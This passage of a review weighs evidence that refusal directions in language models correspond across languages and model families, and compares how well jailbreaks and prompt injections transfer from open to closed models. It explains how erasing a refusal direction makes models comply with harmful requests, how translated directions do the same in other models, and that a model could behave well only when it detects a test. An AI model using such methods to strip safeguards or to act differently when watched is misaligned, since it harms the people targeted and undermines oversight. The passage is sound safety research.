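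*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on one model, Qwen2.5-14B, in three languages with less training text available: Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with after each direction was erased.

| Direction erased | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
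|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 25 | 88 | 92 |
| English | 100 | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| Belarusian | 93 | 96 | 90 | 97 |
| Bashkir | 6 | 44 | 72 | 85 |
| Tajik | 33 | 72 | 89 | 92 |

The Belarusian direction worked almost as well on English requests as the English one. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect on them, and the Tajik direction had a modest one. High numbers in the last two columns mean little by themselves, because the model already complied with most harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the remaining room for compliance each intervention used up:

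$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

This is 0.93 for the Belarusian direction on English requests and 0.01 for the Bashkir direction. Erasing the Bashkir direction even made the model refuse more often in Bashkir.

Ivanova concluded that the Bashkir and Tajik directions fail to control refusal reliably in any of the languages tested. That is a little too strong, since the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25 to 72 per cent. The overall pattern still makes sense, because there is little refusal signal to extract from a language in which the model rarely refuses.

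The signal may also be in a different layer. The Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at the layer used for English, but aligned with it better in later layers. Comparing directions at a single layer can therefore miss a similarity. These results come from one model and machine-translated requests. Ivanova checked the translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi, but is not a native speaker of the three languages.

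The transfer of refusal directions between languages shows that the same kind of language-independent mechanism appears in models from several developers. Even perfect transfer wouldn't show that two models share a direction, because all the languages in a given model share the same weights and coordinates.

### One direction or many

Subtracting one average from another gives only one direction at each layer, so it can't show whether others would also work. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead searched for directions that control refusal when added or erased. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone here contains every positive mixture of a few perpendicular directions. For example, if (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a two-dimensional cone of this kind, then (0.6,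 0.8) and every other direction between them also control refusal.

Perpendicular directions might be part of one mechanism, because erasing one in an early layer can weaken the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that stayed equally strong at every layer when they erased the others. They found several that controlled refusal, although each new one tended to control it less well. Erasing several together in Gemma-2-2B had more effect than erasing one, which suggests they do different things. But the search used the same target answers throughout, so it may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

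If each model has a whole region of directions that control refusal, two researchers could pick different directions and wrongly conclude that the models differ. They would need to compare the regions instead.

Models also refuse for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a refusal direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions, and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety and content policy clustered together, away from those for missing information and things the model can't do.

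Adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect on how often the models refused, though the kind of refusal varied with the direction. The researchers took this to mean that the directions act as a single control knob. But at the strength reported for Gemma, the model refused at least 92 per cent of both harmful and harmless requests, whichever direction they added. Refusal rates that high are weak evidence about whether the directions work differently.

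Erasing directions was more informative. In Qwen-7B-Chat, erasing one category's direction made the model answer between 1 and 74 per cent of the harmful requests it had previously refused, depending on the category. In Gemma, the figure never exceeded 14 per cent. Erasing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 70 to 87 per cent of refusals in the three models tested. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful requests from four different collections, which may help explain why their directions worked so well.

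Sparse autoencoders, the feature-finding networks described earlier, produced similar results in Gemma and Llama. A small core of features, including ones for harmful requests and prohibited content, was active across many kinds of refusal. Other features were active only in particular kinds, such as features for legal disclaimers in refusals to give professional advice. The study didn't match core features between models, so their cores might differ.

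Refusals caused by ignorance are a useful comparison because they don't involve harm. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched requests. In each set, the model should refuse one request because it can't know the answer, refuse another for safety reasons, and answer the other two. For example, a model can't know the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and shouldn't help find a private individual's number. For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the activations for the matching answerable request from those for the request the model should refuse, which removed most effects of topic and wording.

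The two resulting directions had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. Son and colleagues also calculated how much of each direction lay along the line halfway between them, and got 0.92 to 0.95. This sounds like stronger evidence but follows automatically from the cosine $c$:

$$\text{shared part} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

A cosine of 0.75 gives 0.94, and even two perpendicular directions would score 0.71.

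In another test, they trained simple classifiers to tell refused requests from their answerable counterparts. Classifiers trained on safety refusals were 80 to 86 per cent accurate on refusals from ignorance, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Those trained on refusals from ignorance were only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on safety refusals. The direction for safety refusals thus seems to contain more of what the two kinds of refusal have in common.

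Features specific to each kind of refusal became clear mainly in the last layers. In one of the models, the shared direction in those layers favoured words such as "sorry", while the difference between the directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues suggest that a model first selects refusal and then the reason for it. They used only sets on which all six models behaved as intended, so the results might differ for unclear cases.

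A single direction explains refusals of harmful requests better than mistaken refusals of harmless ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found a consistent direction for refusing harmful requests across different tasks, and erasing it cut refusals of those requests from 68 to 20 per cent. But the activations for mistakenly refused requests overlapped with those for requests the model answered, so a different process may cause mistaken refusals.

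These findings are compatible with those of Arditi and colleagues if the direction they found can control refusal but doesn't fully describe it. Intervening on one well-chosen direction can switch off most refusals of harmful requests even though several mechanisms contribute to them. For premise 2, this means two models could share the common core of refusal but differ in the rest, or respond similarly to an intervention while organising refusal differently.

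### Newer models and models that reason in writing

The main results seem to hold in some newer open models. When Son and colleagues repeated their comparison on Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, the cosines were 0.78 and 0.72. Classifiers again transferred much better from safety refusals to refusals from ignorance than the other way round.

Goel and colleagues computed directions in six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They used AUROC to measure how well each direction separated new harmful requests from harmless ones. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All six models scored between 0.97 and 1.00.

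This shows that harmful and harmless requests produce different activations in these models, but not that the direction controls refusal. Goel and colleagues tested this causally only in Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, so the evidence for the other four models is weaker. Erasing the direction cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 95 to 12 per cent in Phi and from 87 to 2 per cent in Llama, while erasing a random direction changed it by at most 2 percentage points.

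Reasoning models raise a further difficulty, because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) studied one such model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Intervening on its activations reversed fewer than half of its refusals when the reasoning it had already written stayed in place, but was much more effective when the model could write its reasoning again. The new reasoning kept some of its effect after the intervention stopped.

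In this model, then, the activations and the written text both carry the refusal, so comparing refusal directions alone would miss the part in the text. Yang and colleagues tested only one small model, and they couldn't run the experiment on proprietary models because they couldn't see those models' unaltered reasoning.

### Evaluation awareness and deception

Researchers have also looked for evaluation awareness, meaning information in a model's activations that distinguishes a test from real use. This matters for safety because a model could behave well only when it is being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) computed a direction for it much as for refusal, by subtracting the average activation in real-use contexts from the average in test contexts. Because tests may also differ from real use on the surface, the researchers compared the direction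 with simple classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) tested four families of open models and found that the signal for evaluation awareness was stronger in larger models, with only minor differences between families. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) covered 11 models from three families and found that the signal's depth in the network shifted with model size in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, but not in Llama 3.2. It included only two small Llama models, so the Llama result may not hold for the family as a whole.

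Like the work on refusal, these studies show that the same method finds a similar kind of signal in several model families. Scherbakov and colleagues go further for deception by comparing concepts drawn from stories, although the directions for those concepts may not be the ones active when a model itself deceives someone.

### What follows for premise 2

The evidence supports a limited version of premise 2. Open models from different developers have the same kind of refusal mechanism. In each model, researchers can compute a refusal direction by the same method, and changing that direction changes how often the model refuses. This does not show that the directions correspond across models, which researchers can test only by mapping a direction from one model into another.

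The similarity may extend beyond the method. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found that models already refuse a substantial share of requests before developers train them to act as assistants. Later training may strengthen a mechanism that the models first learned from internet text. If so, the pressures towards convergence that Huh and colleagues proposed could apply to refusal as well as to harmfulness.

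The largest gap is the lack of evidence from closed models. Anthropic has reported safety-relevant features in one of its production models, but the causal tests of refusal directions described here all used open models. An attacker who relied on premise 2 would have to assume that the target resembles those open models, and only the developer or someone who had stolen the weights could check.

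## Moving a safety direction from one model to another

Researchers test whether two models' refusal directions correspond by taking the direction from one model, putting it into the other, and checking whether it still controls refusal. Copying the direction unchanged almost never works, because each model has its own coordinates. Translating it with a fitted map often works, at least between open models. But fitting the map requires access to the internals of both models, so these results help an outside attacker much less than they might seem to.

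### Why a copied direction fails

Gupta and colleagues worked this out for the two networks introduced earlier, which compute the same function in different coordinates. The first outputs $w \cdot \phi(x)$. The second has the activation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the direction $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ can be any invertible matrix, not just a rotation. Its output is $(Q^{T}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, so a given change to the input harms both networks equally.

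Now suppose the attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to the activations instead. The first network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$, and the second's changes by

$$(Q^{T}w)\cdot\delta = w \cdot Q\delta$$

These are equal for every $\delta$ only if $Q^{T}w = w$, which means both networks read their output along the same direction.

A direction copied unchanged from one network to another can have no effect on the output, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let $\phi(x) = (2, 1)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, so the output is 2, and let $Q$ be a quarter turn anticlockwise. The second network then has activation $(1, -2)$ and direction $(0, -1)$, so its output is also 2. Adding $(1, 0)$ to the first network's activation raises its output to 3. Adding the same vector to the second network's activation gives $(2, -2)$, and its output is still 2.

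If the rotation $Q$ is random, a copied push along $w$ keeps a share $R = \cos\theta$ of its effect, where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. A random rotation is equally likely to turn $w$ in any direction, so $R$ behaves like one entry of a random vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's $H$ entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages $1/H$. With 4,096 entries, the root-mean-square value of $R$ is $1/64$, or about 0.016. The average absolute value of $R$ is slightly lower, at 0.012, which is the source of the earlier figure of just over 1 per cent.

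Large values are extremely rare. The probability that $R$ is at least $t$ in either direction satisfies

$$\Pr(|R| \ge t) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{(H-1)\,t^2}{2}\right)$$

For $H = 4{,}096$ and $t = 0.1$, the right-hand side is about 2.6 in a billion, so a copied push has almost no chance of keeping even a tenth of its strength.

An attacker who knows $Q$ can get the push's full effect in the second network by translating the push before adding it. Adding $Q^{-1}\delta$ changes the second network's output by $w \cdot QQ^{-1}\delta = w \cdot \delta$. In the example, the translated push is $(0, -1)$, which raises the output from 2 to 3. So the second network has the direction, and the obstacle is that an attacker without $Q$ doesn't know where it is.

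### Experiments on real networks

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so they also tested the idea on trained models. They started with ten image classifiers that had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting point. They looked for a single change that would make a classifier mistake pictures of one kind of object for another. Changes to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers they were not built on. Changes to the activations fooled the classifiers they were built on but rarely any others. Making the activation changes larger or building them on up to seven classifiers at once didn't help them transfer.

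The exception was the earliest layer Gupta and colleagues tested, where a change to the activations sometimes carried over. They suggest that the networks have not diverged as much by that point. Still, most of these attacks failed to transfer between classifiers that differed only in their random start.

Their experiment with optimised vectors, described earlier, covered eight language models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They ran each attack five times, and its strength varied a lot between runs, even on the model it was built for. This limits what the experiment can show, but both strong and weak attacks mostly failed on the other models.

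They then fine-tuned one small Llama model on three different datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave them 13 related versions that should be closely aligned. Attacks built on one version consistently worked on others, often as well as they did on the first. The average cosine similarity between two versions' activations for the same prompt, with no map applied, was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for separately developed models.

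CKA was much less informative, because it was above 0.99 for the related versions but also reached 0.99 for some pairs of separately developed models. CKA ignores rotations, yet a rotation between two models stops a copied vector from working. Gupta and colleagues also used only 100 prompts, and by the formula given earlier, pure noise with 4,096 entries would score about 0.98 with that few prompts. A high CKA score is therefore not evidence that an attacker could copy a direction from one model to another.

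### Why image jailbreaks failed to transfer

Researchers already knew that text jailbreaks can work on models they were not built on. But Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) and Rando and colleagues (2024) each found that jailbreaks hidden in images hardly transferred between vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. According to Gupta and colleagues, even images built on eight different models at once failed on new ones. They wanted to explain why text and image jailbreaks differed in this way.

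In many vision-language models, a vision encoder turns a picture into vectors, and a projector converts those vectors into a form the language model can use. The converted vectors can take any value, whereas text is limited to tokens from a fixed list. Gupta and colleagues argue that, for the language model, altering a picture is therefore more like changing its activations directly than like altering text.

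They tested this by running 100 ordinary pictures through several such models. Just after the projector, no two models represented the pictures similarly. By the last layer, models built on the same language model represented them similarly again. When the researchers skipped the vision encoder and projector and optimised the vectors that enter the language model, the attacks did transfer. This suggests that the projectors stop image jailbreaks from transferring between models. However, nobody could upload such an attack as a picture, because it bypasses the parts of the model that process pictures.

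The explanation is plausible but incomplete. An image is still an input to the whole system, and in the simple case every altered input transfers because the two networks agree on all inputs, however strange. Two vision-language models could agree on ordinary photos but disagree on the odd patterns an optimiser produces. Image attacks would then fail to transfer whether or not images count as direct changes to activations. Gupta and colleagues also cite studies in which image attacks did transfer, but those attacks had other aims or used visible content instead of subtle noise. They don't know which of these differences matters most. Their experiments cover only models with a separate projector, whereas most of the largest models are trained on images and text together.

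If image jailbreaks also transfer poorly to closed models, the exact weights would be more useful to an attacker who uses images than to one who uses text.

### Maps between models in the same family

Researchers first fit a linear map $M$ from the source model's activations to the target's. A direction $v$ in the source model should then correspond to $Mv$ in the target. They add or erase $Mv$ in the target and see how its behaviour changes.

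Judging how well a direction transfers requires comparisons. The target's own direction, computed inside the target in the usual way, shows how well a perfect translation should work. A random direction or a scrambled map shows how much effect any disturbance of the same size would have. If the texts used to fit the map include many harmful requests, the map could learn the target's refusals from those examples. A map fitted on harmless text can carry a refusal direction only if the two models' general similarity extends to refusal.

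Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a map between models without running any text. A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation with a vector stored for that token. Models in the same family usually share a list of tokens, so each token has a vector in both models. The researchers fitted a linear map from the source model's vectors to the target's, using 100,000 tokens. The target's vectors are part of its weights, so this method needs the target's model file but no recorded activations.

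They used the map to move directions for seven behaviours, including refusal and flattery, from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters into one with 8 billion. They measured how each direction changed the larger model's choice between two written answers. In most cases, the moved directions had much the same effect as the larger model's own. The refusal questions included whether God exists, where the "refusing" answer was to decline to give an opinion, so the refusal result is weak evidence about refusals of harmful requests. In GPT-2 models, moved directions usually reduced toxic text about as much as the receiving model's own directions did.

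A map between two models' output vectors also works for directions in their middle layers. Lee and colleagues explain that each layer adds to the residual stream, so part of any change made in a middle layer reaches the end of the model, where its effect depends on the output vectors. This explanation is only approximate because it leaves out what later layers do with the change.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed a reason why linear maps should exist at all. Suppose there is one universal set of features, and an input activates the same features by the same amounts $c(x)$ in every model. If each model stores a compressed version of those features, then apart from fixed offsets,

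$$h_S(x) = P_S^{T}W^{T}c(x), \qquad h_T(x) = P_T^{T}W^{T}c(x)$$

where $W$ holds the universal features and $P_S$ and $P_T$ are the source and target models' ways of compressing them. A linear map can then undo the source's compression and apply the target's. Compression loses information, so the map will usually be approximate. The researchers claim this only for models that share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and were trained on the same or similar data.

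They tested it on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They fitted the maps on activations from millions of tokens of web text and other documents, adding real chat conversations for the versions trained as assistants. They then used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a refusal direction in one model, and moved it to the other. Another language model rated the answers as harmless or harmful. The moved direction had about the same effect as the one computed in the receiving model itself, whether it went from the small model to the large one or the reverse. But they tested only 15 answers at each strength, so a measured rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and the test could easily miss a moderate difference between the two directions.

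On most of a larger set of multiple-choice tests, a moved direction changed the larger model's answers in much the same way as the model's own direction did. But Bello and colleagues note that Oozeer and colleagues (2025), working at the same time, got mixed or negative results with linear maps and mainly used a nonlinear one. Success with one pair of Gemma models doesn't show that a linear map is enough in general.

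### Maps between families

Models from different developers usually split text into tokens differently, so there is no ready list of matching tokens. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* dealt with this by using only words that form a single token in every model it compared. For each word, it calculated the direction at a given layer that most raises the model's tendency to produce that word. If $u$ is the word's output vector and $J$ describes the average effect of a small change at that layer on the final activation, the direction is

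$$v = J^{T}u$$

The study fitted a rotation on the directions for 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others, across 56 ordered pairs of models from different families. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, so the study compared these side effects on about 2,500 other words. In late layers, the side effects of a rotated direction had a rank correlation of 0.72 with those of the target model's own direction. The correlation was 0.78 for the best linear map, which can also stretch and shear the space, and about zero for a rotation fitted to scrambled pairs of words. In middle layers, it was 0.78 for the rotation and 0.85 for the linear map. In both cases, the rotation's correlation was about 92 per cent of the linear map's.

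This is surprising, because nothing obvious forces two separately trained models to agree on angles. Part of the reason may be that models rescale activations to a standard length before each layer processes them. Rotation preserves lengths but stretching doesn't, so a model can't stretch its space freely without changing what it computes. This fixes the angles within each model, but it doesn't explain why different models end up with similar angles. The study offers only a conjecture about that, based on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

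The rotation also worked between different kinds of model. The study moved the difference between the directions for two objects, such as a dog and an elephant, from language models into a vision-language model, and added it to one half of a picture. The model named the new object in that half 92 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent using its own direction and 0 per cent using a scrambled rotation. With image classifiers trained without text, a rotated direction had about a fifth of the effect of a native one. All of these directions represent words, not refusal, and calculating them requires the target model's weights.

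Matching layers is also difficult, because a model with 16 layers and one with 36 can't be paired layer by layer. Most researchers pair layers at the same relative depth. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small network that builds the activations of each layer in one model from a weighted mixture of all the other model's layers, with weights that can change from one prompt to the next. They fitted these maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using only about 1,000 general-purpose prompts.

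On 300 new prompts, they checked whether each translated activation was closest to the right activation in the other model. It was in 81 to 85 per cent of cases, compared with 69 to 76 per cent for the best map that paired layers one to one. Their own map also did worse when restricted to one layer at a time. As with the Bashkir refusal direction, comparing a single pair of layers may understate how much the models share.

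Sudakov and colleagues then used a refusal direction from one model to suppress refusals in another. They tested this on three collections of harmful requests and averaged the results over all pairs of models. They compared their map with five other ways of matching the models, with no intervention, and with the second model's native direction. Their map did much better than the other five methods on all three collections.

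Sudakov and colleagues also moved a classifier that predicts whether a model is about to answer a trivia question wrongly. Its AUROC after the move was between 0.66 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. The next-best methods scored 0.65 to 0.66. Part of the signal carries over, but not enough to give developers a reliable warning. The researchers say their method requires internal activations, so only the provider could apply it to a closed model.

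### Safety directions in image generators

In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) moved safety directions from language models into image generators. They computed each direction from 1,000 pairs of descriptions that differed in one unsafe detail, such as whether a man lying in the street was a bloodied corpse. They fitted the maps between models on 27,000 harmless texts, mostly captions and encyclopedia passages, and used no unsafe examples from the target model. They then added the translated direction inside the part of the generator that processes the prompt.

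The table shows the percentage of images that automatic detectors flagged as unsafe, for prompts chosen to produce such images. The two translated directions come from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Image generator | No change | Own direction | Translated, linear map | Translated, rotation | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7 | 8.5 | 11.0 | 3.8 | 28.1 |
| Flux1-Dev | 28.6 | 9.6 | 12.4 | 3.5 | 29.9 |
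| Qwen-Image | 38.4 | 16.3 | 17.1 | 8.7 | 22.2 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4 | 9.1 | 10.5 | 0.2 | 17.1 |

Directions transferred with the linear map worked nearly as well as the generators' own. The two Flux models give the clearest evidence, because a random direction hardly changed their results. In the other two generators, a random direction removed more than 40 per cent of the unsafe images, so some of the improvement there probably comes from disrupting the generator.

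The same problem affects the rotation, which looks even better than the native direction because it left almost no unsafe images on Z-Image-Turbo. It also made ordinary images much worse, and a generator that no longer follows its prompts well will draw fewer unsafe scenes too. The distance of ordinary images from a reference set of safe images, on a standard measure where lower is better, rose from 31.7 to 73.5 with the rotation, compared with 42.1 with the native direction.

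Moving a direction from a chatbot to an image generator was a smaller step than it sounds, because Poppi and colleagues intervened in the generators' text encoders. The encoders in Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo are themselves models from the Qwen family. The directions also represent unsafe content in a description, not a decision to refuse. The results therefore support the view that models represent harmful content in similar ways, but they provide little evidence about whether models share a mechanism for refusing.

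### A direct measurement of refusal

*Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026) reports the largest measured effects on refusal from moving a direction between model families. Cristofano described the source model's refusal direction as a mixture of 20 concepts and rebuilt that mixture from the target model's own versions of those concepts, instead of fitting one map between the two models' activations. The table shows how often each target model refused harmful requests before and after the intervention.

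| Source model | Target model | Refusals before (%) | Refusals after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Ministral-3-14B | 98 | 2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Ministral-3-3B | 95 | 14 |
| Ministral-3-3B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 5 |
| Ministral-3-14B | Qwen3-VL-2B | 92 | 1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 0 |
| Ministral-3-3B | Ministral-3-14B | 98 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | "GPT-OSS-20B" | 94 | 8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GLM-4.6V | 97 | 1 |

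Cristofano ran the fullest set of controls on the second pair, where refusals fell by 81 percentage points. A random direction of the same length reduced refusals by 2 points, and scrambling the match between layers reduced them by about 6. A direction for mathematics, moved in the same way, didn't reduce them at all. These controls make it unlikely that the intervention simply damaged the target. Scores on mathematics and coding tests also changed by little more than a point in any pair.

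Caution is warranted, partly because the paper is a preprint by a single author. It cites the documentation for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b but describes its own "GPT-OSS-20B" as an anonymised internal research model, so it is unclear which model the paper tested. It claims to use only harmless data from the target, but one of its 20 concepts is built from harmful requests and others are built from refusals, which could give the method information about the target's own refusal direction. It also reports sampling 300 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, which Sudakov and colleagues describe as containing 100 behaviours.

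Even so, the general result fits the other studies. Together they are reasonable evidence that refusal directions correspond across small and medium-sized open models. Studies of single models couldn't test this part of premise 2. The results don't show that each model has a single matching direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that control refusal, so a translated direction could work well just because it lies somewhere in the target model's cone.

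### What an attacker could do with a map

All of these methods require access to the target model's internals at two stages. Researchers first need its activations or weights to fit the map or rebuild the direction. To use the result, they then need to be able to control its internal computation or edit its weights. Someone with only black-box access to a closed model can't do either step.

A thief with the weights could do both, but could also just compute the target's own direction, which worked at least as well as a translated one in most of the comparisons here. The main practical advantage of a map is that it can avoid the need for harmful examples in the target. That could help a developer reuse a safety tool on a new model, but it would help a thief little, because lists of harmful requests are easy to find.

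The thief could also apply the direction only to the stolen copy. Erasing refusal there leaves a model that answers harmful requests, which is a serious harm, but it doesn't change the deployed model. The direction therefore adds nothing directly to the marginal attack value of theft. It could add to that value indirectly if studying the direction helped the thief find a text that gets past the deployed model's safeguards.

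Jha and colleagues (2025), whose work Poppi and colleagues cite, translated text embeddings (the vectors that search tools use to represent texts) from one model to another without knowing which vectors in the two models came from the same text. Their method still needs a collection of vectors from the target model, since nobody can work out the shape of a space without any points in it. Outsiders can realistically get these vectors from an embedding service, whose product is the vectors themselves, but not from a chatbot, which returns only text.

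Some developers report each token's probability alongside the text, and an outsider might still learn something from these probabilities. Cristofano suggests that they could support a rough substitute for the internal measurements, but leaves this for future work. Even if this worked, an attacker who knew the target's refusal direction could still only use text to move the target along it.

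## How often attacks found on one model work on another

Premise 3 depends on how often an attack that works on one model also works on another. Published success rates on closed models range from below 1 per cent to above 90 per cent. Most of the low figures come from fixed attacks that researchers found on other models and replayed on leading closed ones, much as an attacker with an open proxy would. The high figures come mainly from older or smaller targets and from attackers that adjust to the target as they go.

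### Early claims and doubts

The claim that jailbreaks found on open models also work on closed ones goes back to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used open models' weights to optimise text that made those models comply with harmful requests, and reported that the same text worked on closed models. Their search method, GCG, uses the weights to compute gradients, which estimate how small changes to the input would affect the output.

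Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested adversarial triggers on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* and found that they transferred inconsistently. The results depended heavily on how developers had trained the target model. Models trained on preferences between answers were extremely hard to jailbreak, even with triggers optimised directly on them, while models fine-tuned on examples often looked safe in ordinary use but were easy to jailbreak. If a target resists nearly all attacks, a failed transfer is weak evidence about whether it is internally similar to the source model.

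### A test on agents

Much of the recent evidence concerns agents, models that can use tools such as email or a bank account. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. The user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is usually the attacker. To resist an injection, an agent has to recognise that an instruction came from someone it shouldn't obey, which may involve different representations from refusing a harmful request. Injection studies are therefore good evidence about whether text attacks transfer between models, but weaker evidence about whether models represent refusal similarly.

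Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used AgentDojo, a simulation in which agents handle office work, banking, travel bookings and Slack messages. In each of these four settings, they paired each of five user tasks with each of four malicious goals, making 80 pairs in total. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action, such as sending an email or moving money. A program checked the simulated environment afterwards, so an agent that only said it would send the email didn't count. Because agents behave differently from run to run, the researchers repeated each search for an attack four times and tried each resulting attack six times.

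To measure transfer, the researchers used GCG to optimise attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, then tried the same attacks unchanged on seven other models. They used 20 task pairs for which GCG had found an attack that worked on Qwen3-4B. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Target model | Attacks built for one task | Attacks built for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
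| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2 | below 2 |

Within the Qwen family, the attacks built for many tasks kept between about half and three quarters of their success. They kept about a sixth on Gemini 2.5 Flash and almost none on the OpenAI and Anthropic models. Model size alone can't explain the difference, because the attacks still worked fairly often on the largest Qwen model, which has almost 60 times as many parameters as the source model.

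Hofer and colleagues' result is narrow because they measured transfer only for GCG attacks, which surround the attacker's instruction with mostly meaningless text, and not for attacks in ordinary language. They also optimised the attacks on a single small model, and acknowledge that using several models at once could improve transfer. They cite newer work by Nurlanov and colleagues (2026), who report that text found without gradients can transfer to closed models.

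### Searching with and without the weights

Hofer and colleagues also compared GCG with TAP, a search method that only needs to query the target model. In TAP, one language model improves its attacks using a second model's scores of the target's replies. On Qwen3-4B, TAP attacks built for many tasks succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time, compared with 24.1 per cent for GCG. For attacks built for single tasks, the figures were 44.6 and 23.0 per cent. TAP was also faster, taking about 2.4 hours per search for attacks meant to work across tasks, compared with almost 22 hours for GCG.

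GCG did worse even though it had access to the weights, which weakens the assumption that an attacker who can see inside a model is always in a stronger position. When the researchers replaced its gradient-guided choices with random ones in two of the four settings, the success rate was about 33 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the original. The gradients seem to have contributed little or nothing.

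A likely reason is that a gradient estimates the effect of very small changes, while swapping one token for another is a large change, so the estimate can easily be wrong. Hofer and colleagues also think that an attack's meaning matters more than its exact tokens, and a language model is better at producing meaningful text than a token-by-token search is. Nasr and colleagues (2025) likewise found gradient methods the least effective of several they tried in AgentDojo.

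Part of TAP's advantage came from using GPT-5 to write the attacks. When GPT-5-mini wrote them instead, TAP's success across many tasks fell to 10.7 per cent, below GCG's 24.1, although TAP still beat GCG on single tasks with 36.6 per cent. An attacker who has the weights can also run TAP, so having them is never a disadvantage. The experiment shows that internal access doesn't automatically lead to better attacks, but such access may still be useful, since gradient search is only one way to use the weights.

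Attacks found by searching directly against GPT-5 worked better than attacks transferred from an open model. TAP, which searches directly, succeeded in about 4.5 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 1 per cent for GCG attacks built on open models. TAP attacks built for many tasks succeeded on 30 per cent of the task pairs at least once over the four searches. The attacks that worked on GPT-5 were of a different kind from those that worked on Qwen, so practising on Qwen would not have prepared an attacker well for GPT-5.

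### The red-teaming competition

Human attackers provide a larger body of evidence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with government institutes and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 anonymised models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, hide this from the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and the success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

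Afterwards, the organisers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 53 per cent of the time on the open model Qwen3 VL 235B, 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16 per cent on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, and 2.5 per cent on Claude Opus 4.5.

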